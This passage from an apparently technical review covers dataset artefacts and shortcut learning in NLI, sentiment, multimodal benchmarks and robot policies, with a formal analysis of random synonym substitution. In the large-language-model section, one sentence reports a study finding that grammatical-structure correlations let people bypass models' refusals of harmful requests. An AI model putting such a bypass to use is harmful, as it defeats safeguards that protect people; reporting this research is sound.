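The code recognises only the negations on its list, whereas the model may respond to anything with a similar meaning. If the SNLI contradiction "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" were changed to say she "is refusing" money, the code would find no negation, since "refusing" isn't on its list. But the sentence would still deny the premise in much the same way. If the model had learned to link denial with contradiction, its prediction might hardly change, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that it hadn't relied on negation.

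"A woman is giving her sticks away" is a better replacement. It contradicts the premise without using negation, so a drop in the model's confidence would be informative. But it also changes more of the sentence, so the drop is harder to attribute to negation alone. A near-synonym could still be used to test whether a model relies on a particular word rather than its meaning.

### Results on sentiment and after retraining

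Ravuru and Srivastava also tested BERT on two collections of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB. In each, they again found ten words or groups of words that were strongly linked to a label, such as "superb" and "terrible". Five of these in SST-2 and eight in IMDB had enough examples to test, and the process confirmed none of them. The average change in probability was 0.26 percentage points for SST-2 and 0.67 for IMDB.

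Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because reviews express their labels through sentiment words. The null result shows only that BERT didn't depend on any one of the patterns tested, not that it ignores sentiment words. A rewritten review must still be favourable or unfavourable, so it has to express the opinion in some other way, which BERT can use instead. The result also comes from a single training run on each collection.

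Reducing reliance on the confirmed NLI patterns improved BERT on HANS, a test set designed to catch models that treat shared words as a sign of entailment. Half of its pairs are entailments, and BERT scored 52.4% before the change, little better than guessing. In the most successful method, Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT together with a small model that received only the confirmed patterns. The small model could already predict labels from the patterns, so BERT had less to gain from learning them. The method also gave more weight to rare combinations of pattern and label.

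BERT's score on HANS rose by 12.58 points to 65.0%, while its accuracy on MultiNLI fell by no more than 1.2 points. RoBERTa's HANS score rose by 4.1 points from 74.5%. BERT's results varied considerably between training runs, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The benefit seems specific to the kind of error that HANS tests, since accuracy on SNLI stayed at about 80%.

The patterns also helped when BERT classified online comments as toxic or harmless. Its accuracy on the group of comments it handled worst rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with 70.1% for an earlier method that used groups labelled by people.

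### Do artefacts explain inconsistent answers?

A model that relies on a stock phrase might change its answer when someone rewords the same idea. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, tested whether artefacts explain such changes. They collected 7,782 rewordings of 1,000 reasoning problems from Mechanical Turk workers and checked that each one preserved the answer. In most of the problems, a model has to decide whether new information makes a conclusion more or less likely. For example, if a woman has thrown a bowling ball, learning that it fell in the gutter makes a strike less likely.

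Their measure of consistency is the probability that a model gets two rewordings of the same problem both right or both wrong. If θ is the share of a problem's rewordings that the model gets right, the consistency for that problem is

θ² + (1 − θ)².

If a model gets 80% of a problem's rewordings right, its consistency on that problem is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, or 68%. The overall score is the average across problems.

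To test the role of artefacts, Srikanth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on only the new information, without the premise or conclusion. They split 750 problems by whether this partial-input model had answered the original wording correctly. The problems it got right probably contained artefacts, and those it got wrong probably didn't. They then measured the consistency of a RoBERTa model that received the full input, weighting the results to reflect the original test sets.

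| Source of problems | Artefacts likely | Artefacts unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Photo captions (SNLI) | 91.4% | 84.0% |
| Everyday events | 87.4% | 86.5% |
| Social norms | 90.9% | 93.5% |

Inconsistency under rewording is not a reliable sign that a model uses artefacts. If artefacts were the main cause of inconsistency, the problems that contained them should have had clearly lower scores, but they didn't. A model can be inconsistent because it handles some wordings less well, and one that relies on an artefact can still be consistent if the same clue remains in every version.

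The study also provides some evidence on whether clues survive rewording. The partial-input model was right about every original problem in the "likely" group. On the rewordings, its accuracy fell to between 77% and 82%, or between 54% and 59% after weighting. Srikanth and colleagues conclude that most artefacts did not survive. That may be too strong, since even the lowest unweighted accuracy, 77%, is far above the 50% expected from guessing. Some decline was also likely because they had selected problems that the model got right in their original wording.

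### Large language models

Most of these experiments used models trained on the dataset in question. Large language models often receive only an instruction, sometimes with a few examples, so they have less opportunity to learn a particular dataset's clues. Examples in the instruction can still encourage reliance on those clues. On the Counterfactual Attentiveness Test, GPT-3 changed its answer for 92.9% of MultiNLI pairs when it received no examples, but for only 62.0% when it received three for each label. Its ordinary accuracy improved with the examples, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

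Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight newer models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7, by deleting all the nouns from NLI examples. They calculated how much of its advantage over guessing each model kept:

R = 100 × (accuracy after deletion − chance) / (original accuracy − chance).

If accuracy falls from 83% to 58% and chance is 33%, the model has kept half of its advantage over chance, so R is 50%. Deleting words also made some models give the same answer almost every time, which can greatly exaggerate the loss. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this where they could. DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 49% of its advantage on MultiNLI with the correction and 22% without it.

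The seven models that answered without reasoning first kept 36% to 70% of their advantage on MultiNLI. On Adversarial NLI, whose writers tried to fool a model, they kept only 14% to 29%. Size made little difference, since versions of the open model OLMo 3 with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters kept 68% and 70% on MultiNLI.

The evidence is against the explanation that the models memorised MultiNLI. Across 80 comparisons using the four models with open weights, examples whose premises appeared in public training data were no more resistant to the deletions than other examples. The newly written pairs, which no model could have seen, provide stronger evidence, because all eight models kept more of their advantage on pairs in MultiNLI's style than on those written without its familiar clues. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis instead deleted function words such as "not" and "some", which carry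 many of the clues, the difference reversed.

This is good evidence that current models can use the clues when other information is missing, but weaker evidence that they rely on them in complete sentences, where the nouns are available. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore treat resistance to deletions as better evidence about a benchmark than about a model.

Sun and Troitskii found in *Shortcuts in the Tail* that further training can make large models rely on artefacts too. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that language models rely on correlations between a sentence's grammatical structure and its subject area, which made it possible to bypass their refusals of harmful requests. The results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 are tentative because the researchers couldn't confirm that those models' training data contained the correlations.

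There is less evidence about models that reason before answering. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* did not test any, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested only Grok 4.7, on 400 examples from each dataset. With nouns removed from the examples, it kept 43% of its advantage on MultiNLI and 38% on Adversarial NLI, and this difference between the datasets was much smaller than for the other models. It still did better on new pairs with MultiNLI's clues than on those without them, so reasoning may reduce the use of such clues without eliminating it.

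## What form do artefacts take when text is paired with images, video or robot actions?

When text is paired with another kind of input, a model can learn to ignore one of the two. A model that answers questions about images can ignore the image if the wording of a question predicts its answer. A robot's control program can ignore the instruction if the scene in front of the robot is enough to predict what it should do.

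### Questions about images

In visual question answering, a model receives an image and a question about it. The opening of a question often narrows the likely answers. Answers to "How many" questions are usually small numbers, so a model that has learned the most common number can answer without counting anything.

Researchers noticed the problem early. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) recount in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* that the 2015 dataset VQA came with baselines that used only the question. On another dataset, Visual7W, models given only the question and the possible answers did nearly as well as models that were also given the image.

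VQA v2, which Goyal, Khot and colleagues released in 2017, pairs questions with complementary images that have different answers. As with Niven and Kao's paired arguments, a model that ignores the images can't be right about both. But the pairs don't make all answers equally common. If one pair has the answers "2" and "3" and another has "2" and "5", a model that always answers "2" is right half the time. A later dataset, VQA-CP, divides the VQA questions so that the usual answers differ between the training and test sets, which lowers the score of a model that has memorised them.

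### Captions

Other benchmarks test whether a model understands how the parts of a scene fit together. Most show an image with a true caption and a slightly altered false one, and the model has to pick the true one. Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, examined 17 such benchmarks and found that the false captions often look wrong even without the image. In one benchmark, the true caption is "The boy is playing in the park" and the false one is "The park is playing in the boy."

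They gave the captions to the language model LLaMA 2, without the images, and counted the caption with the higher probability as its choice. The log-probability of a caption C with tokens c₁, c₂ and so on is

log P(C) = Σ log P(cᵢ | c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁).

Every term in this sum is zero or negative, so a longer caption usually has a lower total, and the total partly measures length. Dividing it by the number of tokens gives a better measure of how plausible the wording is. Udandarao and colleagues also trained models to write captions and then tested them without images. They compared these models with CLIP, a widely used model that scores how well an image and a text match.

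| Method | Uses the image | SugarCREPE | VALSE | VL-Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | No | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| CLIP | Yes | 72.9% | 64.0% | 71.6% |
| LLaMA 2, total probability | No | 70.9% | 63.8% | 71.1% |
| LLaMA 2, probability per token | No | 52.5% | 65.4% | 58.3% |
| Best caption-writing model | No | 82.4% | 62.8% | 79.2% |

On each of the three benchmarks, at least one method that did not use the image did better than CLIP. Length is an especially strong clue in the part of SugarCREPE where the false caption mentions an extra object. Choosing the caption with the higher total probability was right 92.0% of the time there, compared with 77.2% for CLIP. Choosing by probability per token was right only 16.3% of the time, so the false captions were usually more plausible word for word, but their extra length lowered their total probability.

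These scores show that much of each benchmark can be solved without images, but they don't show that CLIP makes no use of them. On SugarCREPE items whose false caption replaces one object with another, CLIP scored 90.9%, while the best method without images scored 71.6%.

The clues arise because people usually wrote the true captions, while fixed rules or language models produced the false ones. SugarCREPE filters its captions with a grammar model and a common-sense model in an attempt to remove such differences. The grammar model scores only 52.7% on the filtered captions, but Flan-T5-XL, another text-only model, scores 79.5%. Udandarao and colleagues conclude that filtering with one model leaves clues that other models can use. They recommend taking true and false captions from the same source and having models match several captions to several images at once.

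### Training on the test set

The usual check for such shortcuts is a blind test, in which a multimodal model answers the questions without the images. This measures how well the model can already answer from its earlier training or by guessing, but not what it could learn from regularities in the benchmark. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest that benchmark makers train a text-only model on the test set before releasing it. They divide the questions into five groups and test the model on each group after training it on the other four, as Namjoo and colleagues did with TruthfulQA. The training text consists of the questions, answer options and correct answers. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the probability that the model assigns to the correct option. For numerical questions, it depends on how close the model's estimate is to the correct answer. Subtracting the model's score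 before this training shows how much it learned from the benchmark.

Brown and colleagues applied this to several benchmarks with the language model Qwen2-7B. Rounding explains the small discrepancies in the last column.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
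| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, which improved most, build their questions from templates. VSI-Bench asks about sizes, distances and positions in videos of indoor scenes, and the answer to more than half of its counting questions is "2". Some of CV-Bench's questions ask which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, and a bookcase is never the closer object in the 42 questions that mention one. These patterns don't come from annotators' habits, but a model can exploit them as it would a stock phrase.

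A blind test alone would have missed much of this. MMStar's questions were selected to require the image, and before training Qwen2-7B scored 24.2 on them, close to the 25 expected from guessing. It scored 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions. After training, its score rose to 39.1 on VSI-Bench but only to 29.5 on MMStar.

The method also distinguishes learnable patterns from outside knowledge. GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a benchmark that requires specialist knowledge, without seeing the images. Since training on MMMU's questions barely improved Qwen2-7B's accuracy, GPT-4o probably knew many of the answers already. As with any partial-input baseline, though, a small gain doesn't prove that a benchmark is free of artefacts.

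To test whether a multimodal model would learn the patterns, Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 questions generated from other scenes with VSI-Bench's templates. Its score on VSI-Bench rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 without it, so the model could have made most of this gain from the text alone.

They then wrote filters for each type of question, based on how predictable its answer was. For example, the height of a dishwasher hardly varies, so a model can estimate it without the video. The filters removed 2,768 of VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions, with this effect on the trained model:

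| VSI-Bench questions | With video | Without video | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,130 | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| The 2,362 left after pruning | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |

Removing the same number of questions at random left the difference at 12.4 on average, so the improvement came from the choice of questions. Automatic selection within each question type produced a smaller improvement, to between 14.1 and 14.7. Some clues survived the pruning, because training still raised the score without video by 11.7 points on the remaining questions. Brown and colleagues did not repeat their audit on the pruned benchmark, and they warn that pruning can create new patterns. The pruning also changed the mix of questions, removing 86% of one type and 2% of another.

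### Speech with video

In multimodal intent detection, a model uses a transcript, sound and video to identify what a speaker is trying to do, such as apologise, joke or taunt. "I hate you too!" looks like criticism in a transcript, but a playful tone can make it a joke. *Text Takes Over* (Mullick, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets of video clips, MIntRec and MIntRec2.0, and found that the transcript alone was usually enough to identify the speaker's intent.

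SDIF, a small model that uses transcript, sound and video, labelled 72.8% of MIntRec's test clips correctly. It scored 69.9% with only the transcript, 28.5% with only the sound and 17.8% with only the video. Mullick and colleagues also looked for the smallest combination of inputs sufficient for each clip. Text alone was sufficient for 69.7% of the clips in MIntRec and 57.9% in MIntRec2.0. Human annotators judged text sufficient for just over 80% of the clips in each dataset.

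Some transcripts contain words that state the intent, such as "sorry" in apologies and "thank" in expressions of thanks. A model should use these words because their meaning matches the label, so they are not annotation artefacts in the way that "couch" is in SNLI. But a dataset full of such clips can't be used to test whether a model also uses faces and voices.

Mullick and colleagues removed every clip that at least two of three text-only classifiers labelled correctly, along with the few clips left in categories such as apologies and thanks. The accuracy of Mistral-7B, a text-only model, fell from 82.9% to 32.4% on MIntRec. Much of that drop was inevitable, since text-only classifiers had chosen what to remove. The results for GPT-4o, which took no part in the selection, are more informative:

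| GPT-4o's input | MIntRec, original | MIntRec, filtered | MIntRec2.0, original | MIntRec2.0, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 60.4% | 44.9% | 42.1% | 26.0% |
| Transcript and video frames | 59.5% | 52.9% | 41.8% | 30.5% |

The frames made no difference to GPT-4o's accuracy on the original datasets but raised it on the filtered ones. The filtered MIntRec has only 108 test clips, so the gain there is about nine clips, but the pattern is the same on the larger dataset.

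Text can also override better evidence from video. For *Words Speak Louder?*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) collected 620 clips in which the words suggest the wrong sentiment, for example because the speaker is sarcastic. They asked three vision-language models whether the speaker's sentiment was positive or negative, first with only the muted video and then with the transcript added. Adding the transcript lowered accuracy by 46.1 to 53.1 percentage points. They chose clips whose words mislead text-only models, so the drop would be much smaller on ordinary clips. Even so, it shows that the models often judged the sentiment correctly from the video alone and then incorrectly once they had the transcript.

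### Repeated instructions to robots

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a robot policy (a program that chooses a robot's movements) that takes camera images and a written instruction as input. Developers train it on demonstrations, each paired with an instruction. The demonstrations are typically recordings of a person steering the robot through a task.

Robot operators often repeat the same task many times, so the instructions repeat too. Fang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoAct2 Action Reasoning Models for Real-World Deployment*, report that BC-Z, a widely used dataset, has only 104 different instructions for 39,350 demonstrations, or about 378 per instruction. In the robot data they assembled from several sources, 22% of the instructions were unique. They had a vision-language model write new instructions, which raised the share to 46%.

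In *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets*, Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues (2026) found similar repetition in other datasets. RT-1, a large dataset of kitchen tasks, contains 577 different instructions, such as "move sponge near orange can", made from only 49 different words. BRIDGE is more varied, with 11,693 instructions and 1,189 words. In every dataset they studied, fewer than 1% of the instructions contain negation. They describe the language but don't test how it affects a policy.

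Repetition would matter less if a policy needed the instruction to choose its task. Often it doesn't, because an operator demonstrates one task over and over in the same scene. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express the problem with conditional entropy, H(x | y), which is the uncertainty that remains about x once y is known. If v is what the camera shows, ℓ the instruction and a the action, the information that the instruction adds about the action is

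I(a; ℓ | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | v, a) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

The inequality holds because this kind of entropy is never negative. If scenes with a cabinet always come with the instruction "open the cabinet", then H(ℓ | v) is zero and the instruction adds no information. If four instructions are equally common in the same scene, the instruction can add at most two bits, enough to distinguish four tasks.

*APT* (2026) applies the same bound to training. If H(ℓ | v) is no more than a small number ε, the best policy that ignores the instruction has a training loss at most ε higher than the best policy that uses it. Ignoring the instruction is also simpler, so *APT* argues that training tends towards it. This fits the evidence that networks learn simple, sufficient features first, but the bound shows only that using the instruction barely lowers the training loss, not that a trained policy will ignore it.

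### Robots told to "do something"

LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, lets researchers compare scenes that reveal the task with scenes that don't. It has four suites of ten tasks each: Spatial, Object, Long and Goal. Each scene in the first three suites has only one task, while the same objects in Goal can be used for several tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer or on a stove.

Lian and colleagues trained one policy with instructions and another without them, which is a partial-input baseline for robots. In *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models*, Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead trained two policies, π₀ and π₀.₅, with normal instructions, then replaced every test instruction with a generic phrase such as "do something". The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

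| Suite | Lian: trained with instructions | Lian: trained without | π₀: normal | π₀: "do something" | π₀.₅: normal | π₀.₅: "do something" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% | 96.8% | 29.2% | 95.4% | 47.8% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% | 98.8% | 43.4% | 98.4% | 56.2% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% | 85.2% | 30.2% | 89.6% | 72.8% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% | 95.8% | 2.2% | 97.2% | 10.8% |

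The policy trained without instructions did almost as well as the normal one wherever the scene revealed the task. On Goal, it succeeded only 9.8% of the time, about what a policy would achieve by performing one of the ten tasks regardless of the instruction. A high score on the other three suites is therefore no evidence that a policy understands language.

The "do something" test checks whether a model relies on the instruction. π₀.₅ still completes 72.8% of the Long tasks when given this phrase, so it must be inferring them from the scene. Lower scores are harder to interpret. π₀ completed only 43.4% of the Object tasks, although the scene alone is enough for a success rate of 99.6%. It may have relied on the instruction without needing to, or the unfamiliar phrase may have disrupted it. Training a new model on partial inputs, as Feng and colleagues advise, addresses this ambiguity, so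 the two tests are more useful together.

A meaningful instruction that conflicts with the learned task is a better test of what a policy follows. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed the object named in an instruction to another in the same scene, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, and changed the goal so that the robot had to handle the new object to succeed. Success fell almost to zero. In nearly all the recorded attempts examined, the robot performed the old task. When told to pick up the butter, for instance, it picked up the alphabet soup. The robots could still move and grasp, so a general breakdown can't explain the failures.

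### Evidence that policies use the words

Fei and colleagues conclude that almost all the models they tested ignore their instructions. That is too strong, because success rates fell by an average of 25.3 percentage points when the instructions were reworded without changing the task, and rewording would not have affected a policy that ignored language completely.

The Goal suite provides clearer evidence. Both π₀ and π₀.₅ succeeded more than 95% of the time with normal instructions, and they could not have chosen the right task so reliably from the scene alone. But a handful of familiar words seems to be enough for them to select a task, so they may not need to understand the sentence. When Zhan and colleagues shuffled the words of each Goal instruction, π₀ still succeeded 91.6% of the time and π₀.₅ 94.8%.

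*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes this as a separate shortcut, in which an instruction triggers a familiar movement and the policy uses vision only to adapt that movement to the scene. Researchers can often still detect the named object in the policy's internal representations, but the paper points out that this doesn't show that the policy has located the object in the image or uses the information to act.

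Language also matters outside LIBERO. Lian and colleagues trained a policy without instructions on two collections of real robot recordings, and it almost never succeeded in simulated scenes that looked different. They present this as evidence of the visual shortcut. But a policy of the same design succeeded 55.2% of the time when trained on the same collections with instructions, so it had evidently learned something useful from that training.

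Policies may differ in how they resolve conflicts between the scene and the instruction. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) traced this conflict inside several VLA models by blocking selected connections. Visual features associated with a familiar task pushed the early layers towards that task. Later layers moved the computation back towards the instruction in some models but not others.

### Why repetition does different harm

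In a dataset like SNLI or VQA, a repeated phrase does harm by giving away the answer. A repeated robot instruction is usually an accurate description of the task, but it causes two other problems. If the policy uses the instruction, it may fail when someone words the request differently from the training data. Training on paraphrases is a natural remedy. If the scene already shows which task to do, however, the policy can learn the task without using the instruction, even when the training data includes paraphrases.

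The entropy bound is only an upper limit, so raising H(ℓ | v) doesn't necessarily make the actions depend more on the instruction. Suppose that every demonstration in a scene shows the robot opening the same drawer, and that a program gives each recording one of eight equally common wordings at random. H(ℓ | v) rises from zero to three bits, but I(a; ℓ | v) stays at zero because the movements don't depend on the wording. If operators instead demonstrated eight different tasks equally often in that scene, each with a single fixed instruction, H(ℓ | v) would also be three bits, but a policy would need the instruction to select the right task.

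## What can random synonym substitution remove in principle?

When a phrase gives away a label, synonym randomisation removes the differences between the synonyms in a group but keeps any link between the label and the group as a whole. Similarly, giving each robot recording one of eight random wordings makes the instructions more varied, but the policy still doesn't need them.

### The procedure

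The method has three steps:

1. Choose the synonym groups. "In order to" and "so as to" could form one. No expression belongs to more than one group.
2. Find every use of these expressions in the dataset.
3. Replace each one with a random member of its group and keep the label. The odds depend only on the group, not on the label or on which member was there before, so the draw sometimes returns the original expression.

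A program can build synonym groups from word vectors, lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, used vectors adjusted to keep antonyms apart and gave each word up to ten neighbours within a fixed distance. A larger distance brought in words that weren't synonyms. When one word lies between two others, the three can end up in one group or two, depending on which word the program processes first.

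Most work on random substitution aims to protect classifiers from attackers who swap words to cause errors. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) applies random substitutions to the input sentence and combines the classifier's answers to the different versions. According to *Text-CRS* (2023), earlier methods gave every synonym the same probability, whereas its own method accounts for each synonym's closeness to the original word. Equal probabilities are better for removing artefacts, because if words close to the original are more likely to be chosen, the replacement still carries some information about which word the annotator used.

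### What the draw removes

Let Y be the label, W the original expression, G its group and W′ the replacement. The program draws a replacement w′ from group g with probability q(w′ | g), whatever the label. Therefore

p(y | w′) = p(y, g) q(w′ | g) / [p(g) q(w′ | g)] = p(y | g).

Every member of the group ends up with the group's own label distribution. If expression w occurs n_w times, this distribution is the average over the members, weighted by how often each occurs:

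p(y | g) = Σ n_w p(y | w) / Σ n_w.

The same limit applies to mutual information, I(Y; W), which measures how much the expression reveals about the label. The data-processing inequality states that processing a signal, whether by a fixed rule or at random, cannot add information about its source. The replacement depends on the original expression only through its group, so

I(Y; W′) ≤ I(Y; G) ≤ I(Y; W).

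Because the groups don't overlap, each replacement identifies its group, so I(Y; W′) can't be smaller than I(Y; G). The two must therefore be equal for any dataset. The rewritten text contains exactly as much information about the label as it would if the program had replaced each expression with the name of its group.

Wang and colleagues' program replaces all the words in a group of synonyms with a single code before the classifier processes them. BERT's accuracy fell only from 92.3% to 89.5% on film reviews and from 94.6% to 94.1% on news topics. Wang and colleagues consider this a success because the codes preserve the meaning that a classifier needs, but the codes also preserve any artefact that comes from meaning.

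### Three cases

The examples below have three equally common labels. The counts for "in order to" and "so as to" are invented. "Nobody" has its real share in SNLI, and "no one" is assumed to have the same share.

| Situation | Expression | Uses | Label | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased synonym | "in order to" | 1,000 | Neutral | 90% | 62% |
| | "so as to" | 1,000 | Neutral | 33% | 62% |
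| Synonym with the opposite bias | "in order to" | 1,000 | Neutral | 90% | 33% |
| | "so as to" | 9,000 | Neutral | 27% | 33% |
| Synonym with the same bias | "nobody" | 2,381 | Contradiction | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| | "no one" | Any number | Contradiction | 99.5% | 99.5% |

With an unbiased synonym, the group has 900 + 333 = 1,233 neutral uses out of 2,000, or about 62%. Substitution weakens the link between "in order to" and the neutral label but creates one for "so as to", which had none. With about 1,000 uses each, both expressions have a z-statistic of about 19, far above the threshold of 5 for SNLI, so an audit that counts suspicious phrases would find two instead of one.

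With 9,000 uses of "so as to", 2,433 of them neutral, the group has 3,333 neutral uses out of 10,000. The artefact disappears from the counts only because the two biases cancel: "in order to" has 567 more neutral uses than expected and "so as to" has 567 fewer. If exactly a third of the 9,000 uses had been neutral, both expressions would have ended up with 39% neutral uses. A common, unbiased synonym can weaken a link but can't remove it completely.

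Even when the biases cancel, the group combined with other words may still predict the label, as the word pairs did in Schwartz and Stanovsky's four balanced reviews.

Swapping "nobody" and "no one" does not remove the artefact, because both expressions have the same link to the label. This is probably usual for SNLI's strongest artefacts, which come from the workers' methods for writing each kind of sentence. If a worker contradicts a premise by saying that nobody is there, the label is the same whether they write "nobody" or "no one". Similarly, "outdoors" and "outside" are both typical of entailments. Synonym randomisation works better against wording habits unrelated to meaning, such as one productive worker's fondness for "in order to".

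Small changes to the procedure can make it less effective. If the program redraws only half of the uses, or adds a rewritten copy of each example and keeps the original, "in order to" in the first situation falls only to 76% neutral instead of 62%. If the program never returns the original expression, the two expressions in a group of two swap biases, so "in order to" falls to 33% and "so as to" rises to 90%.

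### Edits that never change the label

Gardner and colleagues analysed edits more generally. In their procedure, an editor takes a random example from a biased dataset, changes some of the text and labels the result by hand. Two probabilities matter for a word in the edited data:

- The edit sensitivity, s, is the probability that the edit changed the label, given that the word is present afterwards.
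- The flipping probability, e, is the probability that the edit inserted the word, given that it is present afterwards.

Gardner and colleagues combine these with r, the rejection probability from their model of annotator bias. With two labels, the share of the word's uses that carry the favoured label after editing is

p(y′ | x′) = [1 − r(s − es + e/2)] / (2 − r).

Gardner and colleagues state in Proposition 1 that this share is one half only if r = 0 (the data were already unbiased), s = ½ (the edits change the label half the time) or e = 1 (the edits flip every feature). They dismiss the third option as impractical, since the editor would have to add every word to every example that lacks it. They therefore recommend edits that change the label about half the time.

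An edit that keeps the meaning, and with it the label, has a sensitivity of zero. The formula then becomes

p(y′ | x′) = (1 − re/2) / (2 − r).

If the edits never insert the word (e = 0), the share is 1 / (2 − r), the original bias. As e increases, the share moves towards one half, because the edits insert the word into examples that lacked it, which Gardner and colleagues assume have balanced labels.

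Synonym swaps break this assumption. A swap can insert "no one" only where "nobody" or another synonym already stood, and most of those examples are labelled as contradictions. Suppose there are two possible labels and 99.5% of a word's uses carry one of them. If half of the word's uses after editing are new, the formula gives a share of 75%. Swapping "nobody" with an equally biased "no one" leaves the share at 99.5%.

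Proposition 1 also assumes that the features, their chances of flipping and their edit sensitivities are all independent of one another. In a synonym swap, inserting one expression always means removing another, so these quantities can't be independent. For synonyms, the correct formula is a weighted average of the word's old share and the share for the synonyms it replaced:

p(y′ | x′) = (1 − e) p(y | old uses) + e p(y | replaced synonyms).

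This agrees with the table. When the two expressions are equally common, e is one half and the result is 62%. When "so as to" has 9,000 uses, nine-tenths of the later uses of "in order to" are new, so the result is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 27%, or about 33%. Swaps with zero sensitivity can therefore remove an artefact if the synonyms have opposite biases, although Proposition 1 would rule out such a removal. They can also do much worse than its formula suggests.

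Gardner and colleagues say that human edits to language can't realistically meet the guarantee's independence assumptions. They treat the guarantee as a guide to planning and monitoring edits, such as those they examined in BoolQ and IMDb.

Synonym substitution can remove a shortcut only if it changes the feature that the model uses. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, give the example of a model that predicts people's occupations from short biographies and uses gender as a shortcut. Their method rewrites each biography once for each gender and averages the model's predictions. The average no longer depends on the gender in the original text, provided that the averaging weights don't depend on it and the rewriting changes nothing else. Replacing "she" with "this woman" would not help, because both indicate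 the same gender. Similarly, swapping "in order to" for "so as to" changes the relevant feature if the model relies on the exact phrase, but not if it relies on the presence of a purpose clause.

### Artefacts that survive every swap

Random synonym substitution does not remove negation, because the synonyms of a negative expression are also negative. Saying that the woman "is not accepting cash" for her bamboo sticks contradicts the premise just as saying she "is not taking money" does. Joshi and colleagues argue that a model should use features of this kind and that they should not appear equally often with every label, so removing negation from the data would be the wrong aim.

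Synonym substitution leaves a hypothesis's degree of generality unchanged for a similar reason. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* gives the example of the premise "A dog runs in a field" and the entailment "An animal is outside". "Creature" can replace "animal", but it is just as general. "Dog" is more specific, so it is not a synonym. If the premise were about a cat, replacing "animal" with "dog" would mean the premise no longer entailed the hypothesis.

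Random synonym substitution changes sentence length only slightly, and without regard to the label. For example, replacing "in order to" with "to" makes a sentence two words shorter. Such changes add some noise to the lengths but keep the extra detail that makes neutral hypotheses longer. "To help provide for her family" might become "to help support her family", which is still a purpose clause.

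When a hypothesis copies words from its premise, as in entailments made by deleting words from the premise, the program can hide some of the exact overlap by drawing replacements for the two sentences separately. But both sentences still contain words from the same synonym groups, so a model that recognises synonyms can still detect the overlap. If the program makes the same replacement in both sentences, even the exact overlap remains.

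Synonym substitution also leaves grammatical patterns in place, as long as each replacement has the same part of speech as the original word. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* describes an experiment in which three sizes of the language model OLMo 2 learned to complete facts, such as the country in which a city lies. Each type of fact had its own sequence of parts of speech. On familiar combinations of fact and pattern, the models scored 92% to 94% with the original words and 91% to 93% with synonyms. When a fact appeared in another type's pattern, accuracy fell to 40% to 51% with the original words and 40% to 43% with synonyms. The models had learned the pattern, which the synonyms left unchanged. The experiment used synonyms only in the test questions, so it did not directly test training on randomised text, but such training would leave the same patterns in place.

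### How a model can recover the group

The derivation shows that information about the group remains in the text, but a model still has to find it. Pretrained language models can do this more easily because they have already learned from large amounts of text that synonyms occur in similar contexts.

Suppose a simple classifier scores a word by multiplying the word's vector, v(w), by a set of weights. A training step on an example with "nobody" then changes the score of "no one" in proportion to v("nobody") · v("no one"). If the classifier represents each word as unrelated to the others, this product is zero, and the classifier has to learn about "no one" from scratch. If the vectors are nearly the same, most of what the classifier learns about one word carries over to the other, so replacing a stock phrase with several synonyms does little to slow down how quickly it learns the shortcut.

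Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, found that models can link a label to a whole concept. They trained the language model DistilBERT on shoe reviews and found that its representations of words associated with size, colour and style clustered by concept. These clusters were broader than any group a careful synonym program would use, since "taupe" and "teal" are both colours but not synonyms.

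Zhou and colleagues then tested whether the shortcuts depended on a few particular words. For each of eight concepts in reviews of shoes, films and businesses, they masked the ten words most strongly associated with the concept and retrained the model. Their measure of bias is zero if mentioning the concept affects accuracy equally for favourable and unfavourable reviews. Masking reduced the bias for six concepts and increased it for two, and the average fell only from 4.9 to 4.4 percentage points. They explain that reviewers express a concept in many ways, so removing a few words doesn't remove the shortcut. Replacing those words with synonyms would presumably remove even less, because the synonyms would still express the concept.

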